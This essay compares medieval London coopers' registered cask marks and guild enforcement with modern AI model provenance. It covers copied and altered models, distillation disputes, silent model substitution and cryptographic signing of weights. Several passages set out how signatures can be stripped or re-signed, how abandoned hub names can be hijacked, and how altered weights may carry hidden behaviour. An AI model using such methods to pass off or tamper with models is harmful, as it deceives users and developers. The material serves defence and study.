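London kept registers of coopers' marks from 1420 into the sixteenth century, first in the City's books and then in the Company's. The Coopers' Company's shorter chronology now begins the history of the marks in 1420 and omits the longer chronology's puzzling entry for a "first" mark in 1495. Inspection is also well documented, from the search of 1464 through the Act of 1531 to the rule about seals in 1664, which suggests that seals were probably in use. This evidence does not establish that one system ran without a break from 1420, although histories of the marks can give that impression.

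Punishment is much harder to document than inspection. It is difficult to find a named cooper who paid a fine because his mark was missing or because he had put it on a short cask. The fine that the City reduced in 1491 is the closest evidence, but it is indirect. Court records may well contain such cases, since the Company's minute books begin in 1553 and informers had a financial reason to sue. The evidence so far supports saying that London's casks were inspected for centuries, but not quite that the rules were enforced for centuries. Outside London, even inspection is uncertain, because it depended on whether each mayor or constable carried it out.

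Enforcement also has no clear end date. The Company obtained a new charter in 1661 and approved revised byelaws in 1741, but by the 1800s, according to its own history, many of its original functions had largely ceased. The Company attributes this to the growth of industry in other parts of the country, rising imports and wider social change. The wardens' powers had never reached more than two miles beyond the suburbs, so they had no authority over a cask from a distant town unless it came to London. By the early twentieth century most of the remaining coopers worked for brewers and whisky distillers, who took little notice of the Company's regulations, and brewers later switched to metal casks.

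## Did the marks make coopers accountable and deter fraud?

The mayor and aldermen of 1420 presumably expected coopers to take more care over the size of their casks once the City could look up whose mark was on them. The register certainly made it easier to assign blame. It is harder to say whether it reduced fraud, and the rules don't show that it did, because short barrels could have remained common even while they were forbidden.

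Most scholarship on medieval marks deals with cloth, pewter and cutlery. Little of it covers casks, but it is still relevant to the coopers because it explains why craftsmen marked their goods and shows how often the people in charge of quality did their job.

### Liability or brand?

Medieval craftsmen often had to mark their goods so that their guild, the association of a town's masters in one trade, could find and punish whoever had done bad work. Guilds required this because any member could damage the reputation they all shared. In an account reprinted in *Trademark Law* (Beebe, 2017), the legal scholar Mark McKenna draws on Frank Schechter's 1925 history of trademark law and calls these marks "liabilities". Unlike modern trademarks, they were not meant to win customers from other members, which guilds forbade. McKenna thinks that owners who objected to copies of their marks mainly feared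 being blamed for goods they had not made.

The marks exposed coopers to liability, so a cooper who thought only about the fine for a false mark would have marked nothing. Any such mark has this weakness, since the people with the most to hide have the best reason to leave it off. The City addressed this by fining brewers for unmarked casks.

In London, the brewers, who were the coopers' customers, asked for the marks. McKenna's account fits London less well on this point, because he says that concern for consumers was not the main motive for guild rules.

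A mark introduced to hold makers responsible can also become a brand. Beebe includes a law report about a Gloucestershire clothier of around 1590 whose cloth was so good that Londoners who saw his mark would buy it "without searching thereof". Another clothier put the same mark on bad cloth, and a buyer sued. The story is weak legal authority because it comes from a judge's aside in a 1618 case, and the five known reports of that case disagree about whether the clothier or the customer had sued, or omit the story. Still, the lawyers who repeated it evidently found it plausible that a mark could sell cloth. Coopers' marks may have attracted buyers much earlier, if John Hwet took over Thomas Turnour's mark in 1440 because brewers trusted it.

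### Traits that were hard to copy

A mark is only useful to a buyer if other people cannot easily copy it. The economic historian Gary Richardson thinks that medieval marks, at least in England, were too weakly protected to carry a reputation very far. His *Brand Names Before the Industrial Revolution* (2008) argues that counterfeits probably had at least as large a share of the market as they do today. This is a guess, since nobody has figures for medieval trade, but there are examples, including pottery forgeries good enough to fool aristocrats at the time and collectors since. English courts held that a maker's mark was no more his property than his surname. A guild could sue an outsider who passed off inferior goods as its own, but it had no case against someone who sold perfect copies.

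Richardson's theory is that guilds relied instead on traits of the goods themselves that buyers could easily notice, that the real makers could produce cheaply, and that counterfeiters could copy only at great cost. Some pewter rang at a particular pitch when a buyer tapped it with a spoon. A town's cloth had its own weave, or a length and width that depended on the size of the town's looms and other equipment. When the merchants of Douai, in Flanders, asked the king of England to admit cloth of their usual measure, they explained that they could change the measure only at great expense. A forger would have faced a similar expense to imitate Douai cloth.

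The trait showed a buyer only where the goods came from. The guild still had to inspect its members' work, because otherwise the trait would have helped buyers recognise bad goods. According to Richardson, a typical guild confiscated a member's shoddy goods the first time, fined him the second time and expelled him the third. Expulsion was a serious threat, since a guild also lent its members money, buried them and prayed for their souls.

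One of Richardson's own examples suggests that such traits were easier to copy than he claims. He says that smiths elsewhere could not copy the wavy pattern of Damascus steel because they lacked the technique and the right ore, which came from southern India. But he also reports that when researchers chemically analysed swords that scholars had taken for classic Damascus blades, one in four was a convincing counterfeit. The pattern may still have stopped most imitators.

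Richardson lists coopers among the trades whose guilds had rules about quality, but he does not suggest that their casks had a trait of this kind, and it is hard to think of one. A competent smith could presumably have made an iron with another cooper's mark on it. The City's list protected the mark, and so did the cooper who owned it, because he risked 40s. for every short barrel that carried it and had good reason to complain if somebody else was using it.

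This could work in London because the trade was local. Richardson writes mainly about people who bought durable goods once in a lifetime, often from a travelling merchant they never saw again. A London brewer needed casks regularly, could buy them from a cooper a few streets away, and could measure them with a gallon pot, so he had much less need of a trait that nobody could fake.

Where the law did protect marks, they could be worth money. Richardson cites a deed of June 1383 in which Pietro Preda sold Petrolo Tanzio a mark for fustian cloth and the right to sue over it. The provosts of the trade in Milan kept the mark in a copybook, much as the City of London later kept the coopers' marks in its letter-books. But Richardson notes that such protection did not extend far beyond the town that granted it.

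He also considers whether traits that are costly to copy could still protect goods today. Governments protect banknotes this way, with holograms and metal threads. He doubts it would work for most other goods, because modern science lets a competitor take a product apart and learn how to make it. Researchers who look for fingerprints in AI models hope to find traits that are costly to copy or remove.

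### Did guilds police quality?

Richardson's theory depends on guilds having inspected their members' work seriously, and other historians doubt that they did. The leading critic, the economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie, argues in *The Economics of Guilds* (2014) that a guild existed mainly to protect its members' incomes and so was reluctant to punish them. She quotes a German guild inspector who said in 1660 that cloth was sealed "very badly" and that anyone who complained incurred "great enmity". Inspectors had little reason to check anything beyond obvious features such as size, which merchants could see for themselves.

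Ogilvie's most detailed evidence comes from the account books of a worsted weavers' guild in the Black Forest, which cover about two hundred years from the late sixteenth century. *Can We Rehabilitate the Guilds?* reports that the guild imposed many fines for bad quality, but that they were smaller than its fines for any other kind of offence. Ogilvie finds similar leniency in London, where companies often let members off with an apology or a promise to reform, even for deliberately falsifying goods. In the early seventeenth century, 30 per cent of the members of the Apothecaries' and Stationers' Companies had broken their ordinances, though some of those ordinances may not have concerned quality.

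Ogilvie also thinks that guilds used quality rules to keep out cheaper rivals. In 1661 a weaver named Jacob Zeyher complained that his guild would not seal his cloth, although customers in Offenburg wanted that kind. The guild replied that the cloth was terrible, very cheap and bad for the trade. Ogilvie argues that buyers need to know what they are getting, and that low quality does no harm if they know about it and pay less. The London pewterers fined provincial workshops on flimsy pretexts and shared the proceeds with the Crown.

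S. R. Epstein, the guilds' best-known defender, disagreed with nearly all of this. In *Craft guilds in the pre‐modern economy* (2008), he accuses Ogilvie of treating the Black Forest weavers as typical of European industry and of underestimating guilds in England and the Low Countries. He sees the many fines as a sign that guilds took quality seriously, and argues that minimum standards helped buyers by making goods more consistent. Ogilvie replies in *Rehabilitating the guilds* (2008) that so many offences and such mild penalties are better evidence of "indifference and ineffectiveness". She adds that her comparison covers twelve worsted industries, eight of which controlled quality successfully with weak guilds or none. According to *The Trouble with Guilds*, an online account of the dispute, Epstein died before he could respond.

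Ogilvie is more convincing about the small fines, but the number of fines cannot settle the dispute. A hundred fines a year could mean that inspectors caught nearly every offender or only one in fifty. Guild accounts cannot show which, because they do not record how many bad pieces the inspectors missed. Ogilvie's position is also less absolute than the dispute suggests. In a passage from her 2019 book, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Medieval Guilds* (2019), she accepts that guilds sometimes "brought certain benefits to the broader public".

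In 1420 the mayor and aldermen set the rule and the fines, and the coopers did not yet have a charter. Ogilvie names inspection by towns as one of the arrangements that often worked better than a guild, so her criticism has less force against this ordinance than against the later searches by the coopers' own wardens. Richardson would reply that officials lacked the skill to find hidden defects and could check only simple things such as length and weight. Capacity was simple enough for officials to check, but the City probably did need coopers to detect bad timber in other coopers' work.

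The charge that coopers used the marks to exclude rivals is also weaker for 1420 than for later periods. Richardson (2004), in *Guilds, laws, and markets for manufactured merchandise in late-medieval England*, examined charters from 225 British towns and found none that let a town keep out goods made elsewhere. Guilds commonly had power over the quality of their own members' work, but only rarely over anyone else's. London's ordinance somewhat favoured local coopers, since barrels from elsewhere needed their marks, but the coopers' customers had asked for the ordinance.

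The Act of 1531, which banned brewers from making casks, looks much more like the work of the guilds Ogilvie describes. This agrees with Richardson's view that English guilds obtained limited monopolies only under the Tudors. Yet the Act also allowed casks of odd sizes if they were marked with their true capacity. That is close to the solution Ogilvie prefers, because a buyer who knows that a barrel holds 28 gallons can pay for 28.

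### The price of two missing gallons

A rough calculation, with illustrative figures rather than a recorded case, shows how often the City would have had to catch offenders for the fine to work. Suppose a brewer sells ale at the City's price of 1½d. a gallon in an unmarked barrel two gallons short, but charges for a full one. He gains 3d. each time he fills it. If the City catches him, he pays 40s. (480d.) but keeps what he has already made.

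If a brewer fills the barrel only once, the fraud stops being worthwhile when the chance of paying the fine exceeds 3 in 480, or 1 in 160. But if he expects to fill it many times before anyone checks it, his gains build up while the fine stays the same.

| Fillings before one check | Brewer's gain | Chance of a fine needed to deter him |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3d. | 0.6% |
| 10 | 30d. | 6% |
| 50 | 150d. | 31% |
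| 160 | 480d. | 100% |

At one filling a week, fifty fillings take about a year and 160 take about three. After that, the brewer has gained as much as the fine would cost him, so even certain punishment would leave him no worse off. A large fine therefore could not make up for very rare checks.

The result also depends on whether the City charged one fine or a fine for each barrel, which is unclear. A brewer who filled twenty such barrels every week would make 5s. a week and could earn back a single fine of 40s. in eight weeks. A fine of 40s. for each barrel would total £40 and probably ruin him.

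This calculation omits factors that could have strengthened or weakened deterrence. A brewer might have feared losing his customers more than the fine, or might not have been able to pay 40s. at all. But a court might not have convicted him. The shortfall would also have been easy to explain away, since buyers already expected about two gallons of dregs in a barrel and might have blamed the brewing if they found four.

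An official or a rival brewer could tell that a barrel was unmarked just by looking at it, but somebody had to measure it to discover that it was two gallons short. This is probably the best argument that the ordinance deterred something. If officials glanced at even a few barrels in every hundred, a brewer would have been foolish to use unmarked ones for an occasional gain of 3d.

But a dishonest brewer could have asked a cooper to mark the short barrel. The 40s. penalty for a false mark fell on the cooper, although the City could still punish the brewer for giving short measure. If the cooper thought there was a 5 per cent chance that someone would measure the barrel and trace it to him, his expected loss would be 24d. He might have marked it for a slightly larger bribe, and the brewer would have recovered 24d. in eight fillings. The mark would then have made the fraud safer, because a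 registered mark reduced suspicion. Only measuring the barrel could reveal the fraud, and the ordinance as summarised does not specify who was to measure marked casks or how often.

By the same arithmetic, the reduced fine of 1491 would have deterred coopers as well as the old one only if they were 24 times as likely to pay it. Nobody knows how often courts imposed either fine.

### The missing cases

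Several kinds of evidence could show whether the marks worked.

- A record of a bad cask that somebody traced to its maker by the mark would be the most valuable. The printed summaries of the City's letter-books and the Coopers' Company's histories do not seem to contain one.
- Counts of how many casks officials examined, and how many failed, would give the chance of detection that the calculation has to assume. The search of 1464 produced sixty bad casks, but there is no figure for the good ones.
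- Measurements of barrels from before and after 1420 would show whether they became fuller. An archaeologist who found enough of a cask to estimate its capacity, with a legible mark, could compare the mark with the City's drawings. It would take many such finds to say anything about the trade as a whole.
- Records from a town without marks would provide a comparison. Lynn apparently fixed its barrel at 30 gallons in 1446 with no rule about marks, and if its barrels were as honest as London's, the marks may have added little.

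Even a clear improvement after 1420 would be hard to credit to the marks alone. The City also changed how it supervised ale measures that winter, and buyers might have received more ale for that reason.

The lack of traced casks does not prove that the marks failed. If the marks had deterred every cooper from fraud, there would have been no bad casks to trace, and the records would look much the same as if nobody had checked. Complaints are better evidence, and the preamble to the Act of 1531 shows that complaints continued, at least in the country as a whole.

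As long as someone was checking barrels, the ordinance gave London's coopers a strong reason to keep their marks off undersized ones and brewers a strong reason to avoid unmarked ones. It probably deterred some open cheating, but there is no evidence yet of how much, or that buyers of London's ale got fuller barrels because of it.

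## What counts as a counterfeit cask, and as a counterfeit model?

A cooper could cheat by putting his own registered mark on a short barrel. The mark identified him correctly, but the barrel held less than the mark implied. London punished this fraud with a fine of 40s. Someone else could also imitate the cooper's mark, or a brewer could shrink a sound, marked barrel by removing a stave, which Parliament made an offence in 1531. In each case the buyer got a marked barrel that was not what it seemed, but a different person was to blame.

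Most people today would call only an imitation a counterfeit. London cases of imitated coopers' marks are hard to find, but people certainly imitated marks in other trades.

### Copied marks on blades and cloth

On 12 October 1408 London's bladesmiths, who forged blades, and its cutlers, who sold finished knives, complained to the mayor and aldermen. According to British History Online, people from elsewhere in England were selling knives and blades in the City with marks that resembled those of City bladesmiths. The two trades asked the City to ban cutlers from buying them, and the City agreed.

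The summary mentions no penalty for the imitators. They lived outside London and could leave once they had sold their goods, whereas officials could easily find a cutler in his shop. In 1420 the City likewise made brewers liable for using unmarked casks. The ban worked only if cutlers could recognise an imitated mark, and people who handled blades every day probably could. But the outsiders also sold to other Londoners, whom the ban did not cover.

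Nothing in the summary suggests that the imitations were badly made. On 13 October the cutlers complained about the bladesmiths' own work, and the City agreed that two masters from each trade should search blades together. The ordinance of 12 October also stopped bladesmiths from raising their prices without the consent of both trades' masters. The cutlers presumably expected them to charge more once the outsiders' blades were gone. The ban therefore protected City bladesmiths from competition as well as from blame for other people's work.

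The case of the Gloucestershire clothier, whose mark a rival put on bad cloth, raises the question of who is wronged when somebody copies a mark. In the report of *Southern v. How* (1618) published under the judge Popham's name, the clothier sued his imitator, but in Croke's report, the customer who had bought the bad cloth sued. McKenna, in the account that Beebe reprints, points out that Popham did not write the first report, which comes from a group of cases that other people reported after his death.

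English judges of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries nevertheless relied on Popham's version, in which the maker was the victim. In 1742 a maker of playing cards asked a court to stop a rival from using his "Great Mogul" stamp. Lord Hardwicke was hostile to the card maker's claim because it rested on a royal monopoly, but he distinguished it from the clothier's claim, which rested on fraud. In 1878 the court in *Levy v. Walker* said that it protected only the owner of the business and did not act "to prevent the world outside from being misled into anything".

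Croke's version makes at least as much sense, since the customer had paid for good cloth and received bad. Both men had lost something, but with AI models one kind of harm often occurs without the other. A developer may have a serious complaint about a model whose users got exactly what they wanted.

### Six disputed kinds of model

People use words such as "fake", "stolen" and "copied" for at least six different things.

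| What somebody does | Whom it deceives | Whom it harms | Likely legal grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts a false name on someone else's file | Users, and anyone judging the supposed developer's skill | The real developer | Licence, if it requires credit; consumer law, if users pay |
| Alters a genuine release without notice | Users | Users, and the developer whose name is on it | Trademark and consumer law; sometimes licence |
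| Takes or shares an exact copy without permission | Often nobody | The developer | Trade secret, if the weights were secret; licence; perhaps copyright |
| Sells a derivative as an original | Customers and investors | The developer of the base model, and some customers | Licence; consumer law |
| Distils a model against its developer's terms | The developer, if the accounts are false | The developer | Contract and fraud; copyright and trade secret are doubtful |
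| Serves a different model from the one advertised | Users | Users, and sometimes either model's developer | Contract and consumer law; perhaps privacy law |

The details of the law vary between countries, and courts have decided little about weights. Copyright protects human expression, so lawyers disagree about whether it covers weights, which are numbers that a computer calculates during training. This uncertainty also weakens licences. A licence is permission with conditions, and if the developer has no copyright in the weights, it may have a claim only against people who agreed to the conditions, not against a stranger who got the file from one of them.

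Trade secret law protects valuable information whose owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so it does not cover weights that a developer has published. Trademark law protects names and logos. Consumer law forbids misleading descriptions regardless of who owns the weights, but it mainly protects buyers.

### A false name: Llama3-V

In May 2024 three researchers, two of them students at Stanford University, released Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images as well as text. A user of the hosting site Hugging Face, pzc163, soon accused them of copying MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from OpenBMB, a group linked to Tsinghua University in Beijing. The accusation appeared in a discussion thread, *llama3-V project is stealing a lot of academic work*, where OpenBMB later posted its own findings.

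The two models had the same structure and configuration, but different variable names. OpenBMB found that Llama3-V would run on MiniCPM's code once the variable names were changed back. The Llama3-V team said its tokenizer, the component that splits text into units, came from an earlier MiniCPM model, but that model's tokenizer was a different file.

Better evidence came from an unannounced skill. OpenBMB had trained MiniCPM to read Chinese characters written on bamboo during the Warring States period (475–221 BC), using unpublished scans that it had labelled itself. It gave about 1,000 of these images to several models. Llama3-V and MiniCPM gave the same answer 87 per cent of the time, while no other pair of models agreed on any image. MiniCPM made 236 mistakes and Llama3-V made 194, and 182 of these overlapped. If the mistakes had been independent, about 46 would have overlapped. Two unrelated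 models that could read the script would have shared more than 46 because some characters are harder than others, but they would have been very unlikely to share 182.

OpenBMB also added random noise to the weights of a copy of MiniCPM, and the altered copy's results were nearly identical to Llama3-V's. This suggests Llama3-V was MiniCPM with slightly altered weights. Comparing file hashes would not have exposed such a copy, since the files were no longer the same.

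The team deleted pzc163's first query and hid the model's page. According to Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024), the two Stanford students, Siddharth Sharma and Aksh Garg, apologised on 3 June. TechNode (2024) quotes them as saying that their colleague Mustafa wrote the code and that they promoted it without knowing of OpenBMB's work. They promised to withdraw the model. Caixin Global (2024) reports that they apologised for not checking properly.

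Withdrawing Llama3-V could not remove the several thousand copies that people had already downloaded. OpenBMB even made another copy available so that others could repeat its tests. It had published MiniCPM for others to use and mainly objected to the missing credit. The people misled were those who believed that a tiny team had built Llama3-V cheaply, for about $500 according to one commenter. If they used the model, it probably worked about as well as MiniCPM.

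The reverse fraud, releasing a poor model under a famous developer's name, is much closer to the clothier's case. The developer gets the blame, users get a worse model than they expected, and trademark law plainly applies.

### Altered files and exact copies

Somebody who downloads a genuine model, changes its weights and uploads it under the original name is like the brewer who removed a stave. The change may be harmless, such as quantisation, or it may add a hidden behaviour. Most open licences permit changes, so the wrong is usually the failure to disclose them. Users misjudge what they are running, and the original developer may have to answer for faults it did not cause.

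A copied weight file is identical to the original in every bit, and the owner still has the original. Casks had no real equivalent. An imitator who wanted a second barrel with another cooper's mark had to build one from his own wood, with his own mistakes, and an expert might notice the difference. A thief could take a genuine barrel, but then its owner no longer had it.

The release of Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows that a model's files alone may not reveal whether a copy was stolen. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) records that Moonshot published the 1.56 terabytes of weights on 27 July 2026. If an employee had secretly copied the same files from the company's servers the day before, the employee would have taken a trade secret. A day later, anyone could have downloaded identical files with Moonshot's permission. Both copies would have had the same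 hash and given the same answers, and any signature Moonshot had made for one would have been valid for the other.

An unauthorised copy of a model's weights is authentic, so it can pass every test of authenticity. Whether someone is allowed to have it depends on facts outside the file, such as a licence, a contract or a record of who received it. In this respect, stolen weights are more like a stolen barrel than a counterfeit one, since the mark on a stolen barrel still correctly identified its maker.

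Users of a stolen copy may get exactly the model they wanted, but the developer can still lose its lead over competitors and its ability to monitor misuse or withdraw the model. Other people may also be harmed if the developer had kept the weights private because it thought the model was dangerous.

### A derivative sold as an original: Composer 2

In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes a popular AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2. The announcement did not mention that Cursor had built it from Kimi K2.5, a Moonshot model with published weights. VentureBeat reports that a developer known as Fynn discovered this within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a debugging server and reading the model's internal name, which contained "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor had blocked such interception for its previous model and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well.

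Cursor confirmed the connection the same day, and a co-founder, Aman Sanger, said omitting it had been a mistake. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base. It says the company compared possible base models on coding knowledge and other measures, trained the chosen model further on a large dataset, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted coding tasks and was rewarded for good solutions.

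Cursor had not stolen the model. Moonshot said it was proud that Kimi had provided the foundation for Composer 2, and that Cursor had used it through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models. It was less clear whether Cursor had given Kimi proper credit. Moonshot's public licence lets companies use and modify Kimi K2.5, but those with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the model's name in their product. A user quoted this condition in *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a thread on Cursor's forum, and asked why the company had not followed it.

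Cursor, valued at almost $30 billion, probably exceeded the revenue limit. But its arrangement with Fireworks may have had different terms, and without seeing them we can't know whether Cursor broke the licence. Moonshot, which had the best claim to be the injured party, did not complain in public and later changed its licence for Kimi K3.

Cursor had also done substantial work of its own. By its account, the Kimi base took about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2, and Cursor's own training took the rest. The new model scored 61.3 on the company's internal coding test, up from its predecessor's 44.2. An openly licensed derivative like this can be lawful and more useful than the model it came from. The omission mattered because some customers wanted to know where the software they relied on came from, particularly if it was Chinese, and because people may have credited Cursor with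 more of the work than it had done.

### Distillation and the disputes over it

A developer that distils a rival's model trains its own model on the rival model's answers without copying the weights, a little like a cooper who buys a rival's barrels to learn how to make them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation "widely used and legitimate", since laboratories use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic objects to rivals distilling its models covertly, through false accounts and against its terms.

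On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this to its model Claude. It attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, made through a total of some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It based these attributions on internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. OpenAI had been making similar complaints since early 2025. Mahmood, a witness before a US House committee in April 2026, cited a memo on the subject that OpenAI had sent the committee that February.

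More accusations followed in the next few months:

- In June, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reports, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April.
- On 22 July, according to The News International's *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable* (2026), the White House adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by secretly distilling Claude Fable 5.
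- In September three US agencies named six Chinese companies in a joint warning, which Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) describes. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity.
- On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

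The accused companies mostly did not respond in public. TechInformed received no reply from any of the three companies that Anthropic named in February. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says Alibaba had not replied by the time of publication. It quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common industry technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". When the US State Department told its diplomats to raise the issue abroad, TechRadar noted that the Chinese Embassy in Washington had already denied the accusations and said that China values intellectual property.

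Tian is right that the technique is common, but this does not answer the charge of using false accounts. Anthropic's evidence is also hard for outsiders to judge because it comes from the company's own logs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July. That is more than five times the figure Anthropic had given the senators for April to June, so either the activity grew very quickly or the company had traced many more accounts to Alibaba.

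Even perfect logs would show only what a company asked Claude, not how much of its finished model came from the answers. This matters most for the White House's claim about Kimi K3. The day after Kratsios made it, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw a lack of evidence and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. Anthropic's September report of 23 million exchanges from May to July supports the broader accusation against Moonshot. It gives less support to the claim about Fable 5, since it describes the campaigns as aimed at Claude's Opus models and mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or a more powerful class of model.

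The law is unsettled too. False accounts can amount to fraud, and breaking a provider's terms is usually a breach of contract, but a provider may struggle to enforce a contract against a foreign company that signed up under invented names. Copyright is a weak basis for a claim because it may not cover an AI model's answers. Fortune (2026) presents the dispute as part of a longer argument over what separates fraud from standard practice, and notes that Anthropic itself had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case.

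A distilled model sold under its developer's own name is not a counterfeit in the way an imitated blade was, because its weights are new and buyers know who is selling it. Buyers may still be misled if the seller claims to have matched a leading model cheaply and without help, but the company most clearly deceived is the one whose model supplied the answers used in training.

### A different model behind the name

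Anthropic's September report also alleges that Moonshot silently forwarded requests meant for its Kimi models to Claude and showed customers the replies as if they were Kimi's. In one ten-day period, Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with requests from selected customers who used its models through certain coding tools. According to Anthropic, both companies kept exchanges to train their own models.

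Here the substitute may have been better than the model the customers had chosen, whereas writers on this kind of substitution usually worry about a provider that saves money with a weaker model. A customer who judged Kimi by these answers would have overestimated it, and might have been disappointed after downloading the published weights.

The customers' privacy was probably the more serious problem. Anthropic says the forwarded requests included working passwords from major Chinese companies and surveillance footage from Chengdu, and that one DeepSeek customer was handling data from a Russian government agency linked to the Ministry of Defence. These users had chosen a Chinese provider, and some would surely have objected to an American company seeing their data. Anthropic does not know whether Moonshot told its customers about the forwarding. If it did not, they could have a complaint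 under contract, consumer or privacy law, however good the answers were.

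## What does a cryptographic signature on model weights prove?

A valid signature on a model's weights proves that somebody who could use a particular secret key signed exactly those files. It does not show whether that person trained the model, had any right to it or had stolen the key.

Programmers often ask what a signature would add to the hashes that hosting sites already publish. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, replies that a hash can show that a file hasn't changed since the hash was recorded, but not that it was the right file in the first place. An attacker who replaces a model on a website can often replace the hash beside it too, but needs the developer's secret key to forge the signature.

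### From files to a signed manifest

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a standard for signing models in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that it works for models of any size and format. Signing and checking a model takes six steps:

1. The developer's software computes a hash of every file in the model, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer. It can hash a very large file in portions.
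2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest, using a fixed layout so that the same model always produces the same list.
3. It signs the manifest with the developer's secret key.
4. It saves the manifest and signature in a small separate file, along with the public key or certificate that users need to check them. The model's own files stay as they were.
5. If the developer uses the public signing service Sigstore, the software also records the signature in a transparency log, a public record from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed.
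6. After downloading the model, the user's software checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files again and compares the results with the list.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends one signature over the whole list rather than a separate signature for each file. With separate signatures, somebody could combine the weights from one release with the tokenizer from another, and every signature would still be valid. Users can still check only the files they need when there is one signature, which helps when a hub offers the same weights in several formats.

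### Three files, one of them changed

Suppose a developer publishes a model with three files and a signed manifest, and somebody alters the tokenizer before it reaches a user. SHA-256, a common hash function, gives 64 characters for each file, but the table uses four invented ones.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Settings | 09af | 09af |
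| Tokenizer | b362 | e85d |

The signature on the manifest is still valid because nobody changed the manifest. But the tokenizer's hash does not match, so the check fails. The user also learns that the weights are intact.

An attacker might try to hide the change:

- If the attacker writes e85d into the manifest, all three files match the list, but the developer's signature no longer matches the manifest.
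- If the attacker writes a new manifest and signs it with another key, every hash matches and the signature is valid. Only the signer is wrong.
- If the attacker deletes the signature, the user has an ordinary unsigned model.

A user who checks only that a signature is valid would accept a new manifest signed by the attacker. The signing tool *model-signing 1.1.1* therefore requires anyone checking a Sigstore signature to state whose identity they expect and which company handled the login. An attacker can also delete the signature to get past anyone who accepts unsigned models. London had the same problem with unmarked casks and fined the brewers who used them.

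An attacker could also leave the three files unchanged and add a fourth that contains harmful code. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests that hubs could reject models with files that the manifest does not list.

### Keys, certificates and logins

The OpenSSF standard supports several ways of linking a key to its owner.

| Method | How the user connects the key to a name | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
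| Bare key | The developer gives out the public key, and the user must trust the route by which it arrives | A thief who copies the secret key can sign until users hear about the theft |
| Certificate chain | An authority that the user trusts has signed a statement linking the key to a name, directly or through other authorities | The same theft, or a mistake by an authority |
| Keyless signing | A short-lived certificate links a temporary key to a login account | Anyone who takes over the account can sign as its owner |

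In a certificate, an authority connects a key to a name, much as the City's list connected a cooper's mark to a name. A key without a certificate is like a mark in a town with no register.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains the keyless method. A developer, or an automated training system, proves its identity through a login provider such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore then issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Despite its name, the method still uses a key, but nobody has to guard it for years. After the certificate expires, users can check the log to confirm that it was valid at the time of signing.

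The method depends on secure login accounts and on Sigstore working properly. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw in Sigstore that could turn one stolen login token into permanent signing access.

### The log and the coopers' register

The transparency log records each use of the mark, which London never did. An equivalent would have been a book in which every cooper entered every cask.

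A book recording every marked cask would have helped a cooper whose iron had been copied, since he could have looked in it for casks he did not recognise. An AI company can check Sigstore's log in the same way for models it did not release. An insider with the right access can still sign a model, and the company will find out only if somebody reads the log, so Sigstore's claim that the log stops a rogue insider from releasing a model in the company's name is too strong.

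The log also dates each signature, which would have been useful for a mark that changed hands, as Thomas Turnour's did.

### Names that change hands

Many programs fetch a model from a hub by its name alone, usually an account name followed by a model name. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed in 2025 that after an owner deletes an account, somebody else may be able to register the same account name and upload a different model under the old model name. Programs that request the model by name then receive the new owner's files.

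According to SC Media, when an owner moves a model to another account, the hub redirects requests from the old name to the new one. If somebody then re-registers the old name and uploads a model with the same title, the redirect stops, but users may see no error and not notice the change. Unit 42 took over some abandoned names on Hugging Face to demonstrate the problem. It also found models from abandoned accounts in Google's and Microsoft's catalogues.

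A signature helps if the user knows whose signature to expect and the newcomer cannot produce it. Whether the newcomer can produce it depends on what the signature identifies. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle, a model hub owned by Google, automatically signed models as people uploaded them, using each uploader's identity on the hub. If a hub treats the account name as the identity and lets people reuse old names, a newcomer could get a valid signature in the previous owner's name. To prevent this, the hub would need to retire old names or identify accounts by numbers that it never reissues.

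### What the signer vouches for

The signer need not be the developer. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* illustrates the company's "Signed" badge with a page for Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. NVIDIA's signature shows that NVIDIA published those files. Similarly, a London cooper of 1420 could put his iron on a barrel that he had checked but not built.

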